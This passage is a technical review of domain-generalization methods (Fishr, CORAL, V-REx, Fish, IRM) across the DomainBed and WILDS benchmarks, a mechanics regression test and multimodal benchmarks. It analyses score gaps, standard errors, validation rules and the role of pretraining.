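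Many of the methods can behave much like ERM if the hyperparameter search selects a setting where their penalty has little effect. A tie with ERM may therefore mean that the penalty was nearly off, rather than that its benefits and harms cancelled out.

### How much of Fishr's lead comes from Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues added Fishr to this comparison in 2022. The table gives averages for the main methods, with and without Colored MNIST:

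| Method | Test-domain, all seven | Test-domain, without Colored MNIST | Training-domain, all seven | Training-domain, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 70.5% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| Fishr | 70.8% | 71.1% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| CORAL | 69.2% | 71.0% | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| Fish | 69.1% | 70.3% | 67.1% | 69.6% |
| V-REx | 68.2% | 68.4% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| AND-mask | 67.5% | 69.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% |

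Under test-domain validation, Fishr scores an average of 2.1 points higher than ERM across seven datasets. It gains 11 points on Colored MNIST and a total of 3.7 points on the other six, so Colored MNIST accounts for three quarters of the difference. The Colored MNIST gain depends heavily on Fishr's moving average. Without that dataset, Fishr's average is 0.6 points higher than ERM's and 0.1 points higher than CORAL's.

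Under training-domain validation, no penalty helps on the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, Fishr beats ERM by only 0.5 points overall, and CORAL has the highest average of all the methods.

Fishr's lead over ERM is steadier on the five natural-image datasets, averaging 0.7 points under both rules. However, the choice of rule determines whether Fishr or CORAL comes first.

### Gaps and standard errors

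The next table shows Fishr's accuracy minus ERM's on each dataset. The number after ± is the standard error of the difference, calculated from the published standard errors assuming the two methods' errors are independent.

| Dataset | Test-domain validation | Training-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +11.0 ± 1.4 | +0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.1 | −0.2 ± less than 0.1 |
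| VLCS | +0.6 ± 0.4 | +0.3 ± 0.4 |
| PACS | +0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 |
| OfficeHome | +1.8 ± 0.5 | +1.3 ± 0.3 |
| TerraIncognita | +0.6 ± 0.5 | +1.3 ± 2.4 |
| DomainNet | +0.5 ± 0.2 | +0.8 ± 0.1 |

With only three repeats per method, a difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. Among the natural-image datasets, the difference is significant on OfficeHome under both model-selection rules and on DomainNet under training-domain validation. The differences on VLCS, PACS and TerraIncognita could easily be due to chance.

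Averaging over the five natural-image datasets reduces the noise. Fishr then leads ERM by 0.7 ± 0.2 points under test-domain validation and by 0.7 ± 0.5 under training-domain validation, where TerraIncognita causes most of the uncertainty. So Fishr probably improves slightly on ERM in this set-up, but a larger network improves ERM by much more, over five points.

These standard errors don't cover differences between the ERM runs and the Fishr runs. Ramé and colleagues took their ERM scores, like those of most other baselines, from the DomainBed paper. A small change in software or hardware could account for a few tenths of a point. Rerunning ERM alongside Fishr would have removed this doubt.

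Fishr's results also depend on the range of penalty weights searched. Ramé and colleagues say that Fishr is the only method to beat ERM on every natural-image dataset, which holds under test-domain validation when the search draws the penalty weight $\lambda$ from between 10 and 10,000. When they extended the range to 100,000, Fishr's accuracy on TerraIncognita fell from 53.6% to 52.2%, below ERM's 53.0%, so the claim no longer held. Its accuracy on PACS rose from 86.9% to 87.5%, and its average over all seven datasets barely changed, from 70.8% to 70.7%. Ramé and colleagues published both sets of results and called for more discussion of how researchers choose these ranges.

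Ramé and colleagues also rank the methods on each dataset and report a median rank of 2 for Fishr under test-domain validation. Ranks can make small differences look large. On PACS, for example, Fishr is fifth with 86.9% and ERM is eighth with 86.7%.

Fishr's results are less consistent in individual environments than on average. Under test-domain validation, Fishr beats ERM in all four OfficeHome environments. On PACS, it gains 1.4 points on art and 1.7 on photographs but loses 0.5 on cartoons and 1.6 on sketches. Under training-domain validation, it again gains on art and loses on cartoons and sketches. The losses on sketches are close to their standard errors, but they are no evidence that Fishr helps most where the test images look least like photographs.

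### V-REx, Fish and AND-mask on natural images

V-REx has a lower average than ERM mainly because of DomainNet. Under test-domain validation, V-REx scores 30.1% on that dataset and ERM scores 41.3%. On the other four natural-image datasets, V-REx's scores range from 1.6 points below ERM's to 0.5 points above.

A likely reason is that some DomainNet environments are much harder than others. An infographic full of text is harder to classify than a clear photograph, so the risks would differ even for a model that used no spurious features. V-REx penalises this difference and can reduce it by doing worse on the easy images. Group DRO, which concentrates on the environment with the highest risk, also does badly on DomainNet, with 33.4%. The V-REx result also varies greatly between repeats, with a standard error of 3.7 points, perhaps because few of the 20 random settings have a suitable penalty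 weight.

Fish has the opposite pattern, with the best DomainNet score under both rules. It beats ERM there by 2.1 and 1.8 points, margins several times their standard errors. On TerraIncognita it is 2.2 points below ERM under test-domain validation and 1.0 below under training-domain validation. Its averages are therefore close to ERM's and are of little use to someone whose data resembles DomainNet's.

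AND-mask scores below ERM on all five natural-image datasets under test-domain validation. The largest gaps are 3.4 points on DomainNet and 3.2 on TerraIncognita. DomainNet has five training environments, more than any other natural-image dataset in the suite, so conflicting gradient signs can block more of the updates there. But TerraIncognita has only three, so the number of environments can't fully explain the gaps.

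### What the OfficeHome ablation separates

Fishr differs from ERM in several ways at once. It adds a penalty on gradients, applies it only to the classifier, compares variances instead of means, begins after a warm-up and uses a moving average. Ramé and colleagues varied these choices on OfficeHome, and they built IGA into the same code as Fishr so that the two would share everything else:

| Method | Penalised weights | Warm-up | Moving average | Test-domain | Training-domain |
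|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | – | – | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| IGA | All | No | No | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| IGA | Classifier | No | No | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| IGA | Classifier | Yes | No | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| IGA | Classifier | Yes | Yes | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| Fishr | Classifier | No | No | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Fishr | Classifier | Yes | No | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Fishr | Classifier | Yes | Yes | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Fishr and IGA together | Classifier | Yes | Yes | 68.3% | 68.0% |

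Restricting IGA's penalty to the classifier has by far the largest effect, so any comparison between Fishr and the original IGA would mostly measure where each method applies its penalty. The gap between matching gradient variances and matching gradient means is much smaller. Without warm-up or a moving average, it is 0.3 points under test-domain validation and 0.7 points under training-domain validation.

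The full Fishr method beats ERM by 1.8 points under test-domain validation. Matching gradient means in the classifier gives 0.8 points, matching variances instead adds 0.3, and the moving average adds 0.7. The moving average also increases the effective weight of Fishr's penalty, which may explain some of its gain. This breakdown is approximate because the smaller gains are within the noise of three repeats.

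On OfficeHome, V-REx scores below ERM under test-domain validation, both without a moving average (65.7%) and with one (65.5%). The part of Fishr's penalty that applies to the classifier's bias is a form of V-REx, so Fishr's gain on this dataset probably comes from the part that involves the features.

CORAL's results are consistent with this. It reaches 68.4% under test-domain validation and 68.7% under training-domain validation, both slightly above Fishr, although its penalty ignores the labels. Fishr's penalty depends partly on the size of the features, so it also discourages features that are much larger in one environment than another. On OfficeHome, this indirect alignment of the features could explain most of Fishr's gain, in which case the gain would be weak evidence that Fishr finds relationships between features and labels that hold in every environment.

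One could test directly whether Fishr's gain comes from comparing environments by shuffling the examples between environments and training it again, as Shi and colleagues did with Fish. If the gain remained, it would come from some general regularising effect of the penalty.

### Which kind of shift each dataset tests

OoD-Bench's distinction between correlation shift and diversity shift helps explain these results. Ramé and colleagues follow Ye and colleagues in treating Colored MNIST as a test of correlation shift and the other datasets as mostly tests of diversity shift.

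The design of the datasets supports this. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet change the style of the image, and VLCS changes the collection the photographs come from. Rotated MNIST changes the angle of the digits, but it hardly distinguishes the methods because they all score between 97% and 99%.

TerraIncognita is harder to assign to one type of shift. A new camera location brings a new background, which is diversity shift. But if one species appears mostly at one training location, a network can also learn a spurious association between that background and the species. The test location has a different background, though, so the test data may never contain the reversed association that makes Colored MNIST so hard.

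So six of the seven datasets mainly test a kind of shift where an invariance penalty has no clear purpose, because the relation between image and label stays the same. The gains on them are small, as the theory would predict. These results don't show that the penalties fail under correlation shift on natural images, because DomainBed has no natural-image dataset designed to test that.

CORAL and V-REx fit the distinction well. CORAL improves on ERM on OfficeHome but gains only 0.8 points on Colored MNIST under test-domain validation, compared with 9.2 for V-REx. Ramé and colleagues conclude that Fishr is the only method that handles both kinds of shift effectively. The scores support a narrower claim, that with test-domain validation Fishr does about as well as V-REx on the one dataset with strong correlation shift and about as well as CORAL on the others. The broader claim doesn't yet have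 much support, because the only dataset with strong correlation shift is synthetic.

### The dispute over validation

Ramé and colleagues report the results for test-domain validation in the main text and those for training-domain validation in an appendix. They give several reasons for preferring test-domain validation.

One argument is that the right amount of invariance depends on the test environment. If a correlation that varies between environments is still useful at test time, hyperparameter search will select a small penalty weight $\lambda$ and Fishr will behave like ERM. If the correlation is harmful, the search will select a large $\lambda$. We can't tell from the training data which case applies.

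They also point to underspecification, where models with equal accuracy on held-out training data can behave very differently on new data. Training-domain validation can't tell such models apart. They suggest that future benchmarks could select models by their calibration on the training environments, meaning how well predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies of correct answers.

Their last argument is that, in practice, users would label some examples before deployment anyway. They add that DomainBed already limits how often a researcher can use the test data.

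Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete if it lacks its own rule for choosing hyperparameters, because that choice requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They regard making a good assumption as the central problem of the field. They accept results tuned on the test domain as a way to study an incomplete method, as long as researchers label them clearly and tune the baseline in the same way.

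The benchmark also uses more labels than a quick check would, which weakens the practical argument. It sets aside 20% of the test environment, which is about 500 labelled images on PACS, 780 on OfficeHome and almost 20,000 on DomainNet. Someone with 20,000 labelled images from the new environment could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about the datasets themselves, noting that the easiest way to build a classifier for cartoons is to collect some labelled cartoons.

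A quick check with far fewer labels couldn't separate similar models. With 100 labelled images and an accuracy near 68%, the standard error is almost five percentage points, while Fishr's lead over ERM on OfficeHome is less than two. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of test images instead of the number of evaluations, but gave up because the results varied too much.

The model-selection rule can also matter far more than the training method. On TerraIncognita, switching from training-domain to test-domain validation raises ERM's accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0% and Fishr's from 47.4% to 53.6%. Better ways to select an ERM model might therefore improve results on this dataset more than a new objective would.

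In comparing Fishr with ERM, the dispute over test-domain validation matters mainly for Colored MNIST. Fishr's 11-point gain there counts as evidence about correlation shift only if the reader accepts that kind of validation. Otherwise, the remaining evidence is the gains on natural images, which are small under either validation rule.

### Later comparisons

In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared their method, CMA, with ERM, CORAL and Fishr on some of the DomainBed datasets. CMA matches both gradients and Hessians, but they claim only that it performs as well as the best existing methods on those datasets.

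Weight averaging improves on ERM without adding a penalty, by averaging a network's weights from several points in training or from several training runs. Ramé and colleagues left these methods out of their tables because they use their own hyperparameter search and have no reported scores under test-domain validation. They describe the benefits of weight averaging as complementary to those of other methods, so a researcher could in principle combine it with Fishr. ERM with averaged weights is also a second simple baseline alongside plain ERM. A penalty that adds less than a point to plain ERM may add nothing to ERM with averaged weights, and only a comparison under one protocol could settle that.

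*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) changes the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. It criticises methods that steer training in a direction the environments agree on, because spurious features may produce that direction. The criticism fits Fish and AND-mask on Colored MNIST, where the gradients of both training environments at first favour colour.

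Their own method, GENIE, builds on the one-step generalisation ratio. This is the expected fall in test loss after one gradient step, divided by the expected fall in training loss. For a training set of $n$ examples, an earlier theorem gives

$$R = 1 - \frac1n\sum_j \frac{W_j}{r_j + 1/n},$$

where $W_j$ is the share of the total squared gradient that belongs to weight $j$. The signal-to-noise ratio $r_j$ is the square of the weight's mean gradient divided by the variance $\rho_j^2$ of its gradients over single examples. The ratio $R$ is low when weights with noisy gradients receive much of the update.

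GENIE multiplies each gradient by a factor that makes every weight contribute equally to the sum:

$$p_j = \frac{r_j + 1/n}{\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]} .$$

The expected squared gradient over $n$ examples is $\rho_j^2(r_j + 1/n)$, so this factor is $1/\rho_j^2$, and GENIE takes larger steps for weights whose gradients vary less between examples. It also adds noise to the updates and skips some of them at random.

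Suppose that $n = 100$ and that two weights have signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 0.1. If their gradients are equally large, $R$ is 0.950 for ordinary gradient descent and 0.982 for GENIE. Cho and colleagues state that $R$ is always at least as high for GENIE, but this requires further assumptions. If 99% of the squared gradient belongs to the first weight, $R$ is 0.989 for ordinary gradient descent, which is higher than GENIE's 0.982. Cho and colleagues present the link between equal contributions and better generalisation as a conjecture.

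A more basic limit is that the test data in this ratio come from the same distribution as the training data. GENIE doesn't use environment labels, so it can't detect that a correlation changes between environments. On Colored MNIST, take a linear classifier with one weight for colour, the spurious feature, and one for shape, both starting at zero. In the pooled training data, the mean gradients have sizes 0.35 and 0.25, and the variances are 0.13 and 0.19. Ordinary gradient descent takes a first step 1.4 times as large for colour as for shape. Dividing by the variances raises this to about 2.1. The practical version of GENIE limits the factor, which brings the ratio of step sizes back to about 1.4 here, so the step for colour is still larger.

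Cho and colleagues report that GENIE beat other optimisers on the five natural-image datasets and improved existing methods when combined with them. These datasets mainly test diversity shift, so an optimiser that reduces ordinary overfitting could do well on them without finding invariant features. Some of Fishr's small gains may also come from reduced overfitting, and accuracy on these benchmarks alone can't rule that out.

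## Field data, other modalities and large pretrained models

DomainBed's natural-image environments are mostly drawing styles and photo collections, which are easy to gather but seldom matter to anyone deploying a model. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets whose environments are conditions that practitioners do face. The last two columns give ERM's score under familiar and new conditions:

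| Dataset | What the model predicts | Environments | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in a photograph | 323 wildlife cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains a tumour | 5 hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Which genetic treatment cells received | 51 experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Laboratory test results for a molecule | 120,084 molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 |
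| GlobalWheat | Where the wheat heads are in a field | 47 places and dates | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Demographic groups mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image | 16 years in 5 regions | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area seen from space | 23 countries, urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | Reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
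| Py150 | The next piece of program code | 8,421 code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Scores are accuracies in per cent, except on iWildCam (macro F1, which weights all species equally), OGB-MolPCBA (average precision) and PovertyMap (correlation with surveyed wealth). On CivilComments, FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon, the score under new conditions is for the groups on which the model performs worst.

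A lower score in a new place may only mean that the task is harder there. To rule this out on RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the test environments, then evaluated both models there. The second model scored 16 points higher on FMoW. So one model can do well in both the old and new conditions, and the 16 points roughly measure how much a better training method could gain.

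They chose hyperparameters on environments that appear in neither training nor test, such as a third group of cameras. This needs no test data but still favours models that cope with new conditions. For their baselines, it gave test scores at least as good as validation on the training environments did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the reverse on DomainBed, possibly because holding back one of three image styles takes far more away from training than holding back a few dozen cameras.

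### ERM against IRM, CORAL and group DRO

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three other methods on the new conditions:

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
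| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

IRM, CORAL and Group DRO all clearly beat ERM on CivilComments, where every group occurs in training and the difficulty is that some are rare. Group DRO was designed for this situation. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of IRM and CORAL to their own implementation, which samples rare groups more often, rather than to the penalties.

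On the other datasets, IRM and group DRO never beat ERM, and CORAL beats it only on iWildCam. Some scores are far below ERM's. On RxRx1, IRM scores 8.2%, less than a third of ERM's score. IRM should behave much like ERM when its penalty weight is close to zero, so the hyperparameter search probably didn't include a small enough weight.

The environments themselves may cause some of the trouble. OGB-MolPCBA groups molecules by structure, with fewer than four per group on average, so the risk of a single environment is mostly noise. On iWildCam, the mix of species differs from camera to camera, so two cameras can have different risks and gradients even if the model ignores the background. A differing mix of classes can't be the explanation on RxRx1, where every batch contains the same treatments.

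Koh and colleagues did not test V-REx or Fishr, but V-REx extends group DRO, so group DRO's poor results suggest that V-REx might also do poorly.

Unlabelled data, which are often cheap to collect, have not solved the problem either. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) tested several kinds of methods that use them, including some that align features across environments, and found that they had limited success.

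### Fish on six of the datasets

Shi and colleagues tested Fish, which rewards agreement between the average gradients of different environments, on six of the ten datasets. They also ran ERM themselves, and their ERM scores sometimes differ greatly from the original ones:

| Dataset | Fish | ERM, run alongside Fish | ERM, original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 75.3 | 58.1 | 56.0 |
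| Camelyon17 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | 34.6 | 30.9 | 32.3 |
| Amazon | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| iWildCam | 22.0 | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| PovertyMap | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Fish beats both ERM results on three datasets and falls below both on iWildCam. On Amazon and PovertyMap, it roughly matches the ERM result from Shi and colleagues but falls below the original one. Their ERM run scored only 0.29 on PovertyMap, so something in their set-up probably lowered both the Fish and ERM scores there, and the result is weak evidence about Fish.

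Shi and colleagues call Fish the best algorithm on WILDS overall and say it performs similarly to the best method where it doesn't win. The second claim doesn't hold on iWildCam, where CORAL scores 32.8, or on PovertyMap, where the original ERM result is 50% higher than Fish's.

An earlier version of the paper gives different figures. For PovertyMap, it reports the correlation over all areas together, which is 0.80 for Fish and 0.78 for ERM, while the published version reports the lower of the urban and rural correlations. For Camelyon17, it gives the spread of Fish's scores as 0.07 beside an accuracy in per cent, while the published version gives 7.1. With a spread of 7.1 for Fish and an even wider one for ERM, the four-point gain over ERM is no larger than its standard error.

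Fish's gain on CivilComments is much too large to be noise, but its cause is uncertain. Reweighting the examples raises ERM from 56.0% to 69.2% without matching any gradients. Shi and colleagues stress that Fish needs no special sampling there, but their published algorithm takes one batch from every environment in each pass, regardless of the environment's size, so small groups count for more than they do under ERM.

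The most useful control experiment is on FMoW. In its runs, ERM scored 31.7% and Fish 34.3%. When Shi and colleagues shuffled the examples so that batches no longer matched environments, Fish still scored 33.4%. Fish thus kept about two thirds of its gain without any information about environments, although the spread between runs is too wide for a precise figure. ERM trained on batches from one environment at a time scored at most 32.1%.

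The remaining gain may come partly from Fish's last step, which moves the weights only part of the way towards the updated copy. Shi and colleagues note that this resembles a moving average of the weights, and weight averaging alone is known to improve ERM.

Methods of this kind fail on iWildCam and Amazon, possibly because these datasets have hundreds or thousands of environments. In theory, more environments should make it easier to rule out spurious features. But the proofs assume unlimited data from each environment, and a camera or a reviewer supplies at most a few hundred examples.

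### What recorded environments leave unclear

Field data can show how much accuracy a model loses in conditions that matter, and whether a remedy developed on coloured digits helps there. They also include complications that synthetic tests tend to leave out, such as tiny environments and uneven label frequencies.

Results on field data usually can't show why a method worked. On Colored MNIST, researchers can remove the colour and test again, whereas moving from one hospital to another in Camelyon17 changes the patients, tissue staining and imaging equipment together. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that staining matters most, but a higher score at the test hospital doesn't prove that a model relies less on the stain.

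The recorded environments may also fail to separate a spurious feature from a stable one. Suppose that every training camera photographs a certain species almost only at night. Darkness then predicts the species equally well in all the training environments, so an invariance penalty does not discourage its use. A model that relies on it will fail at a new camera where the species is active by day. Someone who already suspected the problem could divide the same photographs by time of day, which might reveal it.

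The unequal noise that can mislead V-REx occurs in real data. Koh and colleagues examined records of pedestrian stops by the New York police, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training a model specifically on the groups or places with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, so they concluded that the data were noisier there, possibly because of biased policing. They left the dataset out of WILDS for this reason.

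In some applications, a good invariant predictor may not exist for the available inputs. Koh and colleagues tried to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell. The same DNA sequence can have different labels in different cells, and even a model trained on all the cell types couldn't do well on all of them. Objectives that compare environments can't fix that unless the model also receives better inputs.

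### An early test on regression in mechanics

Nearly all the tests above involve classification. *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) compares ERM with IRM, V-REx and IGA on a regression problem. Its data come from computer simulations, so the physics is known exactly.

Each example is a square block of material with 28 × 28 cells, and an image of a handwritten digit sets the stiffness of each cell. For a pixel of brightness $b$ between 0 and 255, the stiffness is

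$$E = \frac{b}{255}(s-1) + 1,$$

so the background has stiffness 1 and the brightest parts of the digit have stiffness $s$. The simulation stretches the block in both directions, and the network predicts the change in its stored energy. The two training environments have $s = 100$ and $s = 90$. At such values the digit hardly deforms, and reducing $s$ to 50 barely changes the energy. At 25 or 10 the digit deforms too, so the relation between input and energy also changes.

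A separate experiment plants a spurious feature, the total stiffness of the block. In 9,800 training examples, high total stiffness goes with high energy, and in another 200 the relation is reversed. With a convolutional network, the root-mean-square errors were:

| Test environment | ERM | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $s = 75$ | 22.5 | 8.8 (V-REx) |
| $s = 50$ | 35.8 | 7.9 (V-REx) |
| $s = 25$ | 42.9 | 7.7 (V-REx) |
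| $s = 10$ | 31.2 | 10.6 (V-REx) |
| Spurious relation reversed | 11.0 | 10.3 (IGA) |
| Spurious relation reversed more strongly | 10.9 | 10.1 (IGA) |
| No spurious relation | 13.2 | 11.7 (IGA) |

The penalties helped a great deal when the stiffness changed but very little against the planted spurious feature, the case they are meant for, partly because ERM had little room to improve there. The stiffness map determines the energy without noise, and ERM also did well on Colored MNIST without label noise. With a weaker, fully connected network, ERM's errors on the three spurious-feature tests were 27–30, and IGA reduced them to 16–18. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with letters instead of digits, no penalty improved on ERM with the convolutional network.

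The large gains on changed stiffness may come partly from ordinary regularisation. With the fully connected network, ERM had an error of 2.0 on its training data and 20.9 on held-out data from the same environments, so it was overfitting badly. IRM lowered that held-out error to 16.5, even though the data included no new environments. Comparing IRM with ERM plus a standard regulariser would help show how much of the gain comes from regularisation.

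Simple preprocessing might also have removed much of the difficulty for $s = 75$ and $s = 50$. Dividing each map by its largest value would make the inputs almost identical to those in training, and the energies are almost identical already. Yuan and colleagues left the values unscaled because rescaling might have hidden the differences that the methods were supposed to learn from.

They chose penalty weights by the error on held-out training data, but excluded weights too small to affect training. Because this used no test data, the gains are more impressive than those that depend on test-domain validation. But excluding small weights also kept the penalised methods from falling back to ERM, so the rule was not quite the usual training-domain validation.

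### Video, sound and vibration

A model that combines several kinds of input has more ways to pick up a shortcut. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) compares ERM with eight methods designed for such models. Its benchmark has six datasets for recognising actions, diagnosing motor faults and judging a speaker's sentiment. The inputs include video, sound, text, vibration and optical flow, which describes the motion between video frames.

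Dong and colleagues used training-domain validation throughout. For each method and dataset they tried the default hyperparameters and 10 random settings, then trained the best setting with two more random seeds. In all they trained 7,402 networks. The table gives average accuracies for ERM and five of the methods, using video and sound for the two action datasets:

| Method | Actions in three kitchens | Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | Motor faults | Sentiment |
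|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| CMRF | 63.6% | 69.4% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| JAT | 63.0% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 66.1% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| GMP | 62.6% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 62.4% |
| Trained on the test environment | 71.1% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

V-REx, Fishr and Fish are not among the methods. The most similar methods included are MBCD, which has a term for consistent gradients as one of several components, and GMP, which separates the part of each gradient that helps classification from the part that is stable across environments. Both have clear successes but fall more than three points below ERM on sentiment.

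Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods bring only marginal gains and that none is best everywhere, but their figures are slightly more favourable. When training uses more than one environment, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT all have a higher average accuracy than ERM on every task and every combination of inputs. MOOSA's lead averages 3.5 points and ranges from 1.0 on sentiment to 8.3 on motor faults. None of the three wins in every test environment.

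However, these gains are weak evidence that comparing environments helps. MOOSA adds exercises such as reconstructing one type of input from another, and CMRF looks for flat minima. Only JAT explicitly trains its features to exclude information about which environment an example came from. Dong and colleagues also trained every method on one kitchen at a time, which leaves no second environment to compare. MOOSA then led ERM by 3.7 points, compared with 4.0 when trained on two kitchens, and MBCD led by 5.7, compared with 5.1. Most of these methods' gain doesn't seem to need more than one environment.

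The methods also offered little protection against blur, which was absent from the training data. When Dong and colleagues blurred the test videos of humans, animals and cartoons, every method lost between 8 and 13 points.

### Pretraining and the penalties

Pretraining can matter far more than the training objective. Dong and colleagues tested two families of vision-language models, CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, on the same action datasets without further training. CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, and it classifies an image by finding the class description that fits it best. Qwen2.5-VL is a language model that also accepts images.

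| Model | Actions in three kitchens | Actions by humans, animals and cartoons |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, video and sound | 59.8% | 68.9% |
| Best specialised method, video and sound | 64.9% | 71.0% |
| Largest CLIP model tested | 33.0% | 91.1% |
| Best Qwen2.5-VL model | 39.7% | 87.0% |
| Trained on the test environment | 71.1% | 92.8% |

On humans, animals and cartoons, CLIP leads ERM by 22 points, while the best specialised method leads ERM by two. None of CLIP's advantage comes from an invariance penalty. The pretraining data doesn't account for all of it either, because the networks differ in size and design, and the ERM model also starts from pretrained parts. But the comparison gives an idea of the relative size of the gains. In the posterior-drift experiments on PACS, a larger pretrained network likewise helped far more than metadata did.

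Dong and colleagues think CLIP does well because web images already cover this kind of change in style. This is plausible, since the web is full of cartoons and animals, but they infer it from the scores rather than from a search of CLIP's training data. If they are right, cartoons are not really a new environment for CLIP, and its score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar data. The same doubt applies to PACS and DomainNet for any model trained on web images, because sketches, paintings and clip art are also common on the web.

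On the kitchen videos, by contrast, which are filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, both pretrained models score at least 20 points below ERM. This doesn't rule out that pretraining can help with such data, because ERM was trained on examples of the task from other kitchens and the vision-language models were given none. Both models are also fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

Isolating the effect of a penalty requires every method to start from the same pretrained model. The text datasets in WILDS come close to this, because Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, with each method. On Amazon reviews, IRM and CORAL scored 1.4 and 0.9 points below ERM, and Fish matched the ERM model that Shi and colleagues trained alongside it. On CivilComments, all three scored far above ERM, but the sampling of rare groups confounds that comparison. These results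 give no reason to expect a penalty to help a pretrained language model much, though DistilBERT is tiny by current standards.

Coverage is also not an issue for the motor data, because a small four-layer network processes the motor's vibration and sound, which neither CLIP nor Qwen2.5-VL can take as input. In the hardest of the four operating conditions, ERM reached 42% and MOOSA, the best method, reached 51%, while a model trained on that condition reached 99.8%.
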